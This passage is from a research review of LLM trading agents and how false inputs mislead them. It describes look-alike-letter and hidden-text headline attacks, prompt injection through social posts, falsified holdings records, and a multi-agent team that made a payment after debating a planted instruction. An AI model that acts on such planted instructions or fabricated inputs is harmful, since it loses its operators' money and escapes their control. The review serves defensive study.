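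Barton and colleagues found that the software around the model had a large effect on its trades. Agents saw a list of the three coins with the largest recent gains and chose the third coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. Barton and colleagues also tested several leading models on 416 recorded situations from the platform and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This supports the view that the design of the surrounding software matters more than the model, at least for short-term crypto trading.

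*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its paper-trading account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, though its largest drawdown was also bigger than the fund's. But the account used fixed fallback rules in place of the LLM analysts, and the researchers tested the LLM versions only afterwards, in replays. The gain is therefore better evidence for the system's momentum strategy, which buys shares that have been rising, than for its LLM analysts. Wang also found that a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0% in 2026.

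There seem to be no published live trials of models from late 2026. As of 27 November, Nof1 had not started Alpha Arena's second season, which will let models search the web and reason for longer.

### Market changes during a trial

DeepFund's trial came closest to covering a clear regime change. Its 24 trading days in spring 2025 included the market shock from new US tariffs, and the S&P 500 fell 6.9% over the period. Only one of the nine models made money, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), though some of the other eight may have lost less than the index. The agents traded only five large US stocks, so this was a small test of how LLMs handle a crisis.

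Alpha Arena's first season included a sharp reversal, but not a clear change of regime. After 27 October, Qwen's account fell from about $20,000 to $12,232 (a drawdown of roughly 39%), and DeepSeek's fell from about $20,000 to $10,489 (roughly 48%). Nof1 had given the models no explicit information about market regimes and no record of their past decisions, which limited their ability to adapt.

Other trials compared markets instead of time periods. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days in stock and prediction markets and found that success in one did not carry over to the other.

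The DX data are the most detailed evidence on how agents respond to risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions on the second platform into six groups by how much the coin's price had fluctuated before the trade. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices fluctuated nearly six times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The exchange's rules force a position to close when losses have used up the money behind it. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

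The developers tried to fix this by telling agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same sizes. Positions opened after the calculation ended in forced closure 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest, probably because agents did the calculation more often when planning aggressive trades. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix has to be in the code that handles orders.

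## Experiments that feed false information to a trading system

Nobody is known to have tried to mislead the agents in the live trials. Researchers usually study deliberate deception by running the same backtest twice, once with the original data and once with false information added, and comparing the results. This isolates the effect of the false information. But researchers can plant it anywhere in the system, including places few real manipulators could reach.

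### Early attacks on price predictors

Some early experiments targeted neural networks that predict prices from numerical data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models that used the order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders. Each model was given one minute of Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric or Nvidia and predicted whether an average of the waiting orders' prices would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

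Adding a few well-chosen orders, which needed about $24,000 of capital, cut one neural network's accuracy on Ford data from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut it by only about 3 points. However, the attacker had a copy of the model and knew which orders would arrive later in the minute.

A more realistic version used a fixed pattern of orders, prepared in advance on a different model. On Ford data, one such pattern fooled two neural networks in 24% and 31% of test cases, though it made up only about 1% of the orders on the book. An adversary would need only a trading account and some capital, but placing orders with a plan to cancel them would be illegal spoofing. The first attack mostly failed on Nvidia, whose shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's and traded less, so small orders could change the average only in coarse steps.

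*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack that alters the prices a broker sends to a trading program, without placing any orders. The average change was about 0.02%, or 2 cents on a $100 share. Three neural networks normally predicted the direction of prices over the next five minutes with about 67% accuracy. Under attack, they forecast a rise about nine times in ten, although prices rose in only half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The attack was least effective in a week of February 2018 when the market fell sharply, so a change in market conditions can hurt attackers too.

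The attacker must be a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into the broker's systems or intercepts its data. Nehemya and colleagues also tested two defences, assuming, unrealistically, that the defender knew the attack. One detector missed the altered data and another raised many false alarms. Retraining a network on altered prices reduced the attack's success rate to about 70%, but the network's accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%.

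In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three academic models that used tweets and prices to predict whether 88 stocks would rise or fall between 2014 and 2016. Adding a copy of a genuine tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct. In a simulation of about two years, a portfolio that followed one of the models lost 57% of its value with the attack and 25% without it.

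Anyone can post a tweet, but Xie and colleagues' method uses the victim's model to choose the tweet and the word. They leave attacks without access to that model to future work. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, however, quotes one of the researchers as saying that an attacker doesn't need access to an investor's model or data.

### Headlines altered on a single day

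In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured how much return a trading system loses when it misreads one day's news about one company. Their system used a neural network to forecast prices and a language model to match headlines to companies and score each headline as good or bad news. A fixed rule, rather than the language model, chose the trades. It averaged the scores over seven days, combined them with the price forecast, and bought or sold short when the result passed a threshold.

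The system traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million and paying trading costs. With FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, it earned 19.2% over the 14 months. A version that used only prices earned 7.9%.

Rizvani and colleagues tested two ways to alter headlines without a human reader seeing the change. The first replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. The model then failed to match the headline to the company, so the system ignored the headline. The second added negative text that a web browser would hide but the model would read. The researchers ran about 8,000 tests across different stocks and days, each altering only one stock's headlines on one day.

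With FinBERT, the look-alike letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden text reduced it by an average of 3.2. The largest reduction was 17.7 points for both methods, from an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Using look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines one day later raised the return by 4.6 points.

The effect varied widely between models. For the look-alike letters, the results included:

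| Model | Return without attack | Average change, up or down (points) | Worst loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 3.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted best, matching 88% of the altered headlines to the right company, compared with 97% of the originals. FinBERT matched fewer than 1% of the altered headlines. Reasoning ability alone doesn't explain o3's result, because the related o3 Pro matched only 46%. Hidden text still reversed o3's reading of 40% of headlines, and the model's average confidence rose, so an operator could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

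The average loss with FinBERT is surprisingly large. News about all ten stocks over 14 months added 11.3 percentage points to the system's return, but losing one stock's headlines for one day reduced the return by about a third of that on average. In the worst case, the system returned only about 1.5%, far less than the version that used no news.

One likely reason is that changing one trade changes the cash available for later ones, so a small difference can grow into a large gap between two backtests. The original run may also have been lucky, in which case almost any disturbance would tend to lower its return. Comparing the attacks with accidents, such as a randomly missing headline, would show how much of the loss came from the attack.

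The researchers also built a filter that converts the look-alike letters back to ordinary ones. It stopped every attack of that kind in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But an attacker could use other characters that the filter doesn't cover, and it doesn't protect against hidden text.

Owners might not notice such an attack, because the system usually still makes a profit. Finding the cause later would also be hard. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of manipulated inputs don't record which inputs each decision used or where they came from.

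### One false component at a time

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when false information enters different parts of an LLM agent. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a replay of October 2025, with no trading costs. An "adaptive" agent decided which tools to use and when, while a "procedural" agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. The paper does not name the language model the agents used.

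The researchers falsified one component at a time and left market prices unchanged in these four tests:

| What was false | Adaptive: clean | Adaptive: attacked | Procedural: clean | Procedural: attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News and social media | +11.6% | +5.3% | not reported | +5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | +7.8% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| Stored trading records | +7.8% | +1.9% | +1.0% | −0.2% |
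| Current holdings | +7.8% | +9.8% | +0.9% | −61.0% |

False reports of the agent's holdings caused by far the largest loss. The procedural agent's software kept reporting that the agent owned a stock, so the agent kept selling it. Because the rules allowed short selling, each sale increased its bet that the price would fall, but the price rose. The agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and it lost 61% of its money in a month. Its rules for choosing trades had not changed, but nothing compared its reported holdings with the separate, correct record of its trades.

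The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. Its software always reported that it owned none of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying more. The stock happened to rise, and these purchases increased the agent's return, but they also made the account more volatile. An attack can therefore control an agent's trades without costing it money. In a falling market, the same error would probably have caused a large loss.

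Altered instructions made the adaptive agent place 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had nearly all its money in one stock. The procedural agent's trading hardly changed. The procedural agent also seemed to cope better with fake news. It never put more than 19% of its money in one stock, compared with 77% for the adaptive agent. But it kept nearly three-quarters of its money in cash on average, which would limit the damage from any bad decision. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this kind of structural constraint rather than to an ability to recognise false stories.

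In a separate test, a compromised tool falsely showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60% in a day, and the adaptive agent spent $1,900 on their shares. When the tool reported a recovery the next day, the agent sold them all. A day later, the false prices had stopped, but the agent still mistakenly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings and did nothing.

The smaller differences in the table mean little, because *TradeTrap* covers one month and reports a single result for each condition. The procedural agent's clean return was 0.91% in one comparison and 0.99% in another, so a fall from 0.91% to 0.57% could easily be chance. The 61% loss is much more convincing, because the record of trades shows how it happened.

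### Manipulated crypto prices

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep trading well as market data become less reliable. It gave 12 models four versions of historical cryptocurrency prices. The first was clean. The second had random price changes, typically of about 2%, and occasional jumps in trading volume. The third added misleading trends, such as a price that seems to break out of its usual range. The fourth contained coordinated false signals aimed at common trading rules.

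Each agent received a score from 0 to 100, based on its total return, Sharpe ratio, share of profitable trades and largest drawdown. The clean version is the baseline:

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Misleading trends | False signals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
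| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven others | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

Yuan and colleagues think the seven models in the last row seem very robust because they barely traded or simply bought and held. An agent that ignores the market is hard to mislead, but it can't profit from good information. Giving one of these models, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason left its average crypto score almost unchanged.

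Gemma scored highest on clean data, but its score fell the most when noise was added. Its strategy may have depended on small price movements that the noise hid. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are better examples of resistance, because they seem to have traded actively and their scores hardly changed.

The manipulation expected to be strongest did little harm overall. Seven of the 12 models scored higher with false signals than with clean data, and Gemma did worse with random noise than with signals designed to mislead it. This may be because the false signals targeted common trading rules rather than each model's weaknesses. An adversary who could watch an agent and adjust the signals might do much more harm. The crypto section had only six tasks and each model ran once, so part of Gemma's 28-point fall could be due to chance.

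### What a real manipulator could reach

The adversary has very different kinds of access in these three experiments. Someone who wanted to alter a headline without changing how it looks would have to control what the publisher releases, intercept the news on its way to the trading system, or tamper with it at a data provider. A dishonest publisher could do this fairly easily, but Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering at a large data provider unlikely.

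The researchers also surveyed 27 people in financial technology, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. Of these, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a bad trade, but 16 said data providers prepare the news their industry uses. An altered headline would have to survive the provider's processing, which the experiment did not test. Investors who collect news from websites themselves may be more exposed, because three of the four popular web-scraping tools the researchers checked kept hidden text and none converted look-alike letters.

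Most of the attacks in *TradeTrap* require access to the agent's own software or tools. Someone who can change the agent's account records may be able to place orders or steal money directly, as the intruder in aixbt's control panel did, so the tests of false records are more useful as a guide to accidents than to attacks. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away all its tokens, was also wrong about what it owned, though no attacker had changed its records.

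The distorted prices in *TraderBench* could come from a compromised data feed. Otherwise, a manipulator would have to trade enough to move the real price, which might be affordable in a small cryptocurrency but very expensive in bitcoin.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests the most realistic adversary, who can only post text in public. The experiment covered about 10,000 decisions by a simple agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, trading 15 US stocks. Its main measure was the attack success rate, which usually means the share of decisions open to change that an attack turns into the one the adversary wants. Wang and Saxena instead count any change in the agent's action or the number of shares as a success.

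By that measure, false financial information succeeded 62% of the time and prompt injection 14%. The agent usually ignored text telling it to abandon its instructions, but those instructions told it to act on news, and it had no way to check whether a story was true. In a second set of 990 tests, each attack tried to make the agent take a particular action, and the agent switched to that action in 48% of them.

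More capable models resisted some attacks but not all. In a small test of five attacks, the success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-5 ignored a false report of a scandal at a company when it owned none of the stock, but the same report often changed its decision when it already owned some. Attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 70% of the time when its trading instructions were aggressive and 28% when they were conservative.

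The way a test presents false news can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46% of the time when a fake item appeared as an ordinary headline, but never when the same item appeared in a separate block marked as adversarial.

Even in this experiment, the researchers put the fake item directly into the text the agent read. A real manipulator's post would first have to get past whatever software selects the agent's news. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included this selection step in a test on bitcoin data. Fake items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved but changed only 27% of its decisions. The adversary also had more power than a stranger on social media, since it could change part of the agent's instructions and learn from its responses. Giving the agent a structured summary of past prices to compare with the news made it more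 resistant.

### Whether the attacker would make money

An attacker doesn't gain what the victim loses in a backtest. When an altered headline makes a system miss a good trade, the attacker doesn't receive the money it would have earned. The 17.7-point loss in the Tesla test accumulated over the following 14 months, through many trades with different buyers and sellers. The attacker also couldn't have known in advance that altering Tesla's headlines would hurt the victim so much, or that altering Nvidia's a day later would help it. A rival who only wants to hurt a fund might accept that uncertainty, but someone trying to make money probably wouldn't.

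An attacker could try to profit by taking a position before planting the false news. None of the three main experiments tests this, because they are backtests, which leave out how the agents' orders affect prices.

Wang and Saxena ran their agent on six stocks for two months, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowing power. A single fake news item barely changed the final account balance, which was slightly higher on average than without the attack. Repeated fake good news raised the balance by an average of $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also increased drawdowns. Repeated fake bad news lowered the balance by an average of $309. In each case, the attacker chose the direction of the trade, but the profit or loss depended on how prices moved afterward.

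Wang and Saxena estimate that an attacker might earn about $10 by trading ahead of a deceived agent, and so would need about 1,000 such agents to make $10,000 before costs. This is a rough calculation based on how much orders move the price of a thinly traded share, not a measured profit. It assumes that each agent can spend $20,000, about 12 times the average agentic account at Robinhood.

The result would depend heavily on the stock. If 1,000 average Robinhood accounts put all their money into one company at once, they would buy about $1.7 million of shares. That would hardly affect the price of Tesla, which has billions of dollars of shares traded every day, but it could sharply raise the price of a very small company. The Emulex hoax was profitable because many investors reacted to the same false story. An attack on AI agents would also need many of them to react to the same false information,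 and the attacker would have to sell before the price fell back.

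## Experiments that attack teams of trading agents

Many LLM trading designs divide the work among several agents. This could protect a system from false information, because other agents may notice or outvote one agent's mistake. But the agents also rely on each other's reports, so one false report could mislead all of them.

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used team of agents modelled on a trading firm. Four analysts report on a company's accounts, news, social media and share price. One researcher argues for buying and another against, and a facilitator decides which has the better case. A trader then proposes an order, a risk team debates it, and a fund manager makes the final decision.

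### Attacks on each role

Na and colleagues attacked a version of this team in which the risk manager makes the final decision. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin. The test covered 305 decisions, one per asset on each of 61 trading days from January to March 2026, after the models' training data ended.

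Each attack had a target decision, either buy or sell. Its success rate is the share of the team's non-target decisions that it changes to the target. Suppose a team would buy on four of ten days without an attack, and hold or sell on the other six. If an attack meant to make it buy turns two of those six decisions into buys, its success rate is 2/6, or 33%. Changing a hold to a sell doesn't count in this example.

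| Attack | Role attacked | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fabricated news | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions in posts | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One-sided arguments | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reversed objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False order to suspend risk rules | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

For the first two attacks, an adversary only has to publish text that the analysts read. Falsifying a tenth of the news changed about a fifth of the decisions that could be changed. Falsifying 80% of the articles raised the attack's success rate for buying from 19% to only 31%.

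The results varied widely between assets. False good news turned 55% of the available Microsoft decisions into buys, but only 5% of the Tesla ones. False bad news turned 10% of the Microsoft decisions and 56% of the Tesla ones into sells. Without an attack, the team mostly bought Microsoft and never bought Tesla, so false news may work best when it pushes a team in the direction it already leans. But Apple showed the reverse pattern, and some of these percentages are based on fewer than 25 decisions.

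Each role faced a different attack, so Na and colleagues do not treat the table as a ranking of roles. The last three attacks require someone to change an agent's instructions or input from inside the system, which is much harder than publishing a false story. The risk manager made the final decision, so no other agent could correct it. If the trader had made the final decision, an attack on the trader might have succeeded just as often. The trader's figure may be low because an uncompromised risk manager rejected its proposals, though the experiment did not test this.

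### When a majority vote protects the team

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues used three analysts, who covered market data, social media and news, and combined their reports in four ways:

- *Central*: one decision agent reads all three reports.
- *Linear*: the agents work in sequence, each passing its output to the next.
- *Hybrid*: each analyst revises its report after reading the others', and a decision agent combines the results.
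- *Vote*: the majority decides.

The attacks used false news, hidden instructions in social media posts, and a reversed objective for the market analyst. With GPT-4.1, the success rates were:

| Target and analyst attacked | Vote | Hybrid | Linear | Central |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sell: news | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Sell: social media | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Sell: market | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
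| Buy: news | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Buy: social media | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Buy: market | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

Voting gave almost complete protection against attacks that aimed to make the team sell, but it was the weakest structure when false news or posts aimed to make the team buy. When false news makes the news analyst vote to buy, the team buys only if at least one of the other two analysts also votes to buy, which completes a majority. At least one honest analyst was already voting to buy on 44.6% of the days open to change, which is close to the 44.2% success rate of false news. Honest votes to sell were presumably much rarer, since the undisturbed team sold only once in 305 decisions.

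Relying on the majority of analysts also fails when an adversary controls that majority. When Na and colleagues attacked two of the three analysts instead of one, the attacks' success rate at making the team buy rose to 68.7%, both with false news and with hidden instructions.

Voting works best when team members make different mistakes. If three analysts are each independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Language models learn from similar text, and *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and Chen, 2026) notes that their errors are strongly correlated. When three different models disagreed on general test questions, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A team whose members all run on one model may share even more errors.

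Na and colleagues gave each of the four structures a score for how much of a false signal should survive. The score is 0 for a vote and 1/(1 + k) for the others, where k is the number of extra steps in which agents combine reports. This gives 1 for the central structure, 1/2 for the linear one and 1/3 for the hybrid. They devised the score after seeing the results, and it fits the average success rates of the four structures well, with correlations of 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for the Chinese model Qwen3. But across 240 combinations of model, attack, target, structure and asset, the rank correlation was only 0.18. For example, when false news was meant to make the teams sell, Qwen3's hybrid team changed 29.0% of its decisions, compared with 16.7% for the central team, even though the hybrid structure has the lower score. Letting analysts read each other's reports may have spread the false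 story instead of diluting it.

Na and colleagues designed these structures by building on *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which studied ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work. The central structure did much worse against Na and colleagues' attacks, perhaps because careless errors are easier to spot than a false story written to be believed.

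### Debate and the last word

Experiments outside finance suggest that discussion doesn't reliably protect a team from false information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some members of three-agent teams that answered general questions. When only one member had read it, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents that didn't talk to each other. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse because the misinformed agent persuaded the others. When most members had read the false passage, debate helped by up to 24 points.

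The misinformed agent had more influence when it spoke last. Honest agents that disagreed with it then adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. In teams that voted, a one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MADBench* that debate between agents can make one kind of attack less likely to succeed and another more likely. When they planted false documents in the sources of three out of five agents, the attack succeeded about three-quarters as often as it did against a single agent. But in another test, a team asked to update an address found a planted instruction to make a payment. Only two of the five agents favoured paying at first, but after the debate all five did, and the team sent $98.70. A single agent given the same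 task read the instruction and did not pay.

Liu and colleagues also took control of the coordinator that gives the final answer, and the attack succeeded every time. As with the risk manager, an adversary who controls the last step can ignore the other members, however well they deliberate.

### Changed decisions and lost money

Na and colleagues also estimated how much each changed decision cost. They simulated an account that started with $100,000, traded one asset, and paid no trading costs. The account invested all its cash after a buy decision, sold its entire holding after a sell decision, and did nothing after a hold decision. The researchers then replaced a single day's decision with the one made under attack and compared the final balances.

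The attack on the risk manager changed 97% of the decisions open to change, but the median successful attack changed the final balance by $0. This is partly because the account could only be fully invested or fully in cash. Changing a hold to a buy had no effect if the account already held Apple shares, nor did changing a hold to a sell if it was in cash. An account that could buy in smaller amounts or sell short would probably be affected more often.

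The attacks rank differently by average loss than by success rate. The attack on the risk manager lost an average of $43 per attempt, while the attack on the researcher, which succeeded less often, lost $60. Reversing the trader's objective earned the account an average of $40 per attempt, because a few large gains outweighed the $85 loss that a successful attack usually caused.

A sustained attack had clearer effects. Without one, the voting team's return was 12.3 percentage points higher than that of buying and holding the same assets. False good news throughout the quarter cut this advantage to 0.3 points. The central team's advantage fell less, from 5.4 points to 1.4.

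This doesn't necessarily mean that voting is financially fragile, because the undisturbed voting team chose to neither buy nor sell 96% of the time and probably owed much of its advantage to staying in cash while prices fell. False good news made it buy, and it then did about as well as anyone else who owned those assets. In a rising market, the same false news might have increased its returns.

### Following false posts through a team

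*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how a false signal changes as it passes through a team. Agents based on GPT-4o-mini traded Apple shares in a replay of the period from 1 November to 1 December 2021. Three analysts covered social media, news and company accounts. They reported to a coordinator, whose decision then went through a risk controller.

The adversaries spread false information only through social media. One posted favorable and unfavorable claims at random, while another posted only unfavorable ones. Between 15% and 75% of the posts the social media analyst read were false. The researchers set these shares directly, so they did not test how hard it would be to get that many false posts past the software that selects posts. They averaged the results over five runs.

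Their main measure is the belief shift, the average difference between an agent's forecasts with and without the attack:

belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − forecast without attack)

A negative number means that the attack made the agent more pessimistic. When 30% of the posts were false and all of those were negative, the results were:

| Structure | Shift in social media analyst | Shift in final forecast | Change in monthly return (points) |
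|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | no separate analyst | −1.36 | −5.6 |
| One coordinator | −1.08 | −0.54 | −3.2 |
| Two coordinators | −0.96 | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| Bull and bear coordinators | −0.90 | −0.57 | −0.6 |
| Three overlapping coordinators | −1.02 | −0.39 | −0.6 |

The signal faded mainly because the coordinator also heard from two analysts whose information had not been manipulated. In the last structure, three coordinators each focused on a different pair of sources, and a fourth agent combined their views. The coordinator that compared news with company accounts hardly changed its forecast, which limited the change in the final forecast. This defence might work much less well if an adversary planted the same story in the news and on social media, as voting worked much less well when Na and colleagues attacked two analysts.

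The team with separate bull and bear coordinators lost much less money than the team with one coordinator, even though its final forecast was no more resistant to attack. As in Na and colleagues' experiment, how far an attack moved the team's opinion poorly predicted how much money the team lost.

False posts did more harm when they were consistent and numerous. With one coordinator, the loss rose from 0.6 points when 15% of posts were false to 3.2 at 30% and 4.4 at 75%. Random posts did not clearly harm returns. But when 30% of posts were false, they shifted the coordinator's forecasts by 0.27 and the social media analyst's by 0.16, so a coordinator can also amplify the input it receives.

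When the experiment was repeated with a small Qwen model, the first three structures ranked in the same order and the last two again lost the least. Sua and colleagues also tested TradingAgents itself. With 30% false posts, the social media analyst's forecast shifted by −1.05 but the final forecast shifted by only −0.24, and the return fell by 2.0 points. TradingAgents' Sharpe ratio improved under attack because its returns also became less variable, which shows that the ratio can be misleading over a single month.

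### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, teams were harder to mislead than a single agent, and the way they combined reports made a large difference. In Na and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, attacks meant to induce buying succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent and 29% to 48% against the four teams. That comparison probably overstates the teams' advantage, because one of the three attacks rewrites an agent's objective, which in a single-agent system gives the adversary control of the whole decision.

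Neither study tested the strongest current models. When Liu and colleagues had three of five agents push the same wrong answer, those agents changed the team's correct answer in 28.3% of cases with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Today's trading teams may resist such attacks better than older ones did. But Liu and colleagues used general questions, many of which a capable model can answer without relying on the other agents. A model can't tell from its existing knowledge whether a company lost a customer this morning, and in Wang and Saxena's small test, GPT-5 resisted false financial information no better than GPT-4o.

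Sua and colleagues argue that testing more stocks and months would mainly make their estimates more precise. This may be true of their estimates of how the signal spreads, but probably not of the losses. Apple's shares rose by about a tenth during their test, so making the team pessimistic was bound to cost it money. In a month when the shares fell, the same false posts could have saved it money. GPT-4o-mini may also have memorized how Apple's shares did in late 2021, which would have made it harder to mislead.

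Na and colleagues avoided the memory problem, but their main measure treats each day's decision separately. It can't show whether a team would correct itself the next day, after the company denied the story, or keep the story in its memory and continue to trade on it. Their five assets also receive constant news coverage, which gives honest analysts plenty of other reports to compare with a false one. For a small company with two or three articles a month, one fabricated story could be most of what every analyst reads.

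## Gaming of credit, fraud and insurance models

Borrowers, card thieves and claimants can often change a model's inputs without breaking into anything, and some of the ways to do it are legal. A loan applicant, for example, supplies data that the lender asks for and bases its decision on. That is easier than planting a false news story to mislead a trading agent, because the person who plants it can't be sure that the agent will read it.

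### When gaming pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game with two moves. A lender first publishes its rule for approving applicants. Each applicant then decides whether to change their data, at some cost, to get a better decision. If x is the applicant's original data, y is the cheapest version that the rule approves, and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from one to the other, the applicant makes the change when:

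c(x, y) < value of approval

Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 and over, approval is worth $300 to an applicant, and raising a score by a point costs $10 without making the applicant any more likely to repay. An applicant with a score of 580 spends $200 to gain $300, but one with 565 would have to spend $350, so doesn't try. Everyone less than 30 points short of the cut-off games the rule, so the lender approves people with original scores from 571 upwards.

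A lender that expects this can raise the cut-off to 630. Only applicants with original scores above 600 then find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so the lender approves almost exactly the people it wanted. But sound borrowers with original scores from 601 to 629 must spend between $10 and $290 to qualify for a loan they would have got without that expense if nobody gamed the rule. They also all end up with a recorded score of 630, so the lender can no longer use the score to offer the safer borrowers among them a lower interest rate.

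This fix depends on everyone facing the same costs. If half the applicants can raise their score for $5 a point and the other half pay $20, a cut-off of 630 lets in people from the first group who started at 571 or above, but only those who started at 616 or above from the second. No single cut-off can then approve the right people, because a recorded score of 630 partly reflects how cheaply the applicant could raise it.

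Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently learn a near-optimal rule when applicants' costs of changing their data have a simple structure, for example when reaching a given version of the data costs the same wherever the applicant started. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only locally best, which no small change can improve. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a lender may still find a rule that is good enough.

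Many lenders keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argue that this is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy makes gaming harder mostly for people who apply once, since a fraudster who can apply many times under different names can learn from each decision.

### Gaming and real improvement

Some borrowers raise their score without gaming the model. Paying off a credit card, for example, probably makes someone more likely to repay a loan, because it lowers their monthly bills. Borrowing $2,000 from a friend for a week to make a bank balance look healthy may raise the score by the same amount, but it doesn't make repayment any more likely. A lender should want to encourage the first and discourage the second.

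Gaming is a distribution shift that changes the relation between score and repayment, whereas improvement changes only the inputs. Suppose there are equally many applicants at each score, and 5% of borrowers with an original score of 600 default, compared with an average of 8% of those between 571 and 599. If everyone in the lower group games their score up to 600, they outnumber the borrowers who originally scored 600 by 29 to 1, and the default rate at 600 rises to 7.9%.

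In practice the two can be hard to separate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account was to qualify for a larger loan. Those customers are responding to the lender's rule, but they also have savings to fall back on. The paper's model leaves out such cases, along with students who "game" an exam by studying for it. The paper also notes that gaming can sometimes help a lender. If reliable borrowers find it easier than others to keep a high balance for six months, doing so is a useful signal.

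### A field experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to based on data about how people use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about someone who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

To measure such gaming, the researchers built an app that recorded the phone use of 1,557 people in Nairobi, but not the content of their calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app instead paid people if their phone use suggested a certain characteristic. For example, it offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week for using their phones like a high earner.

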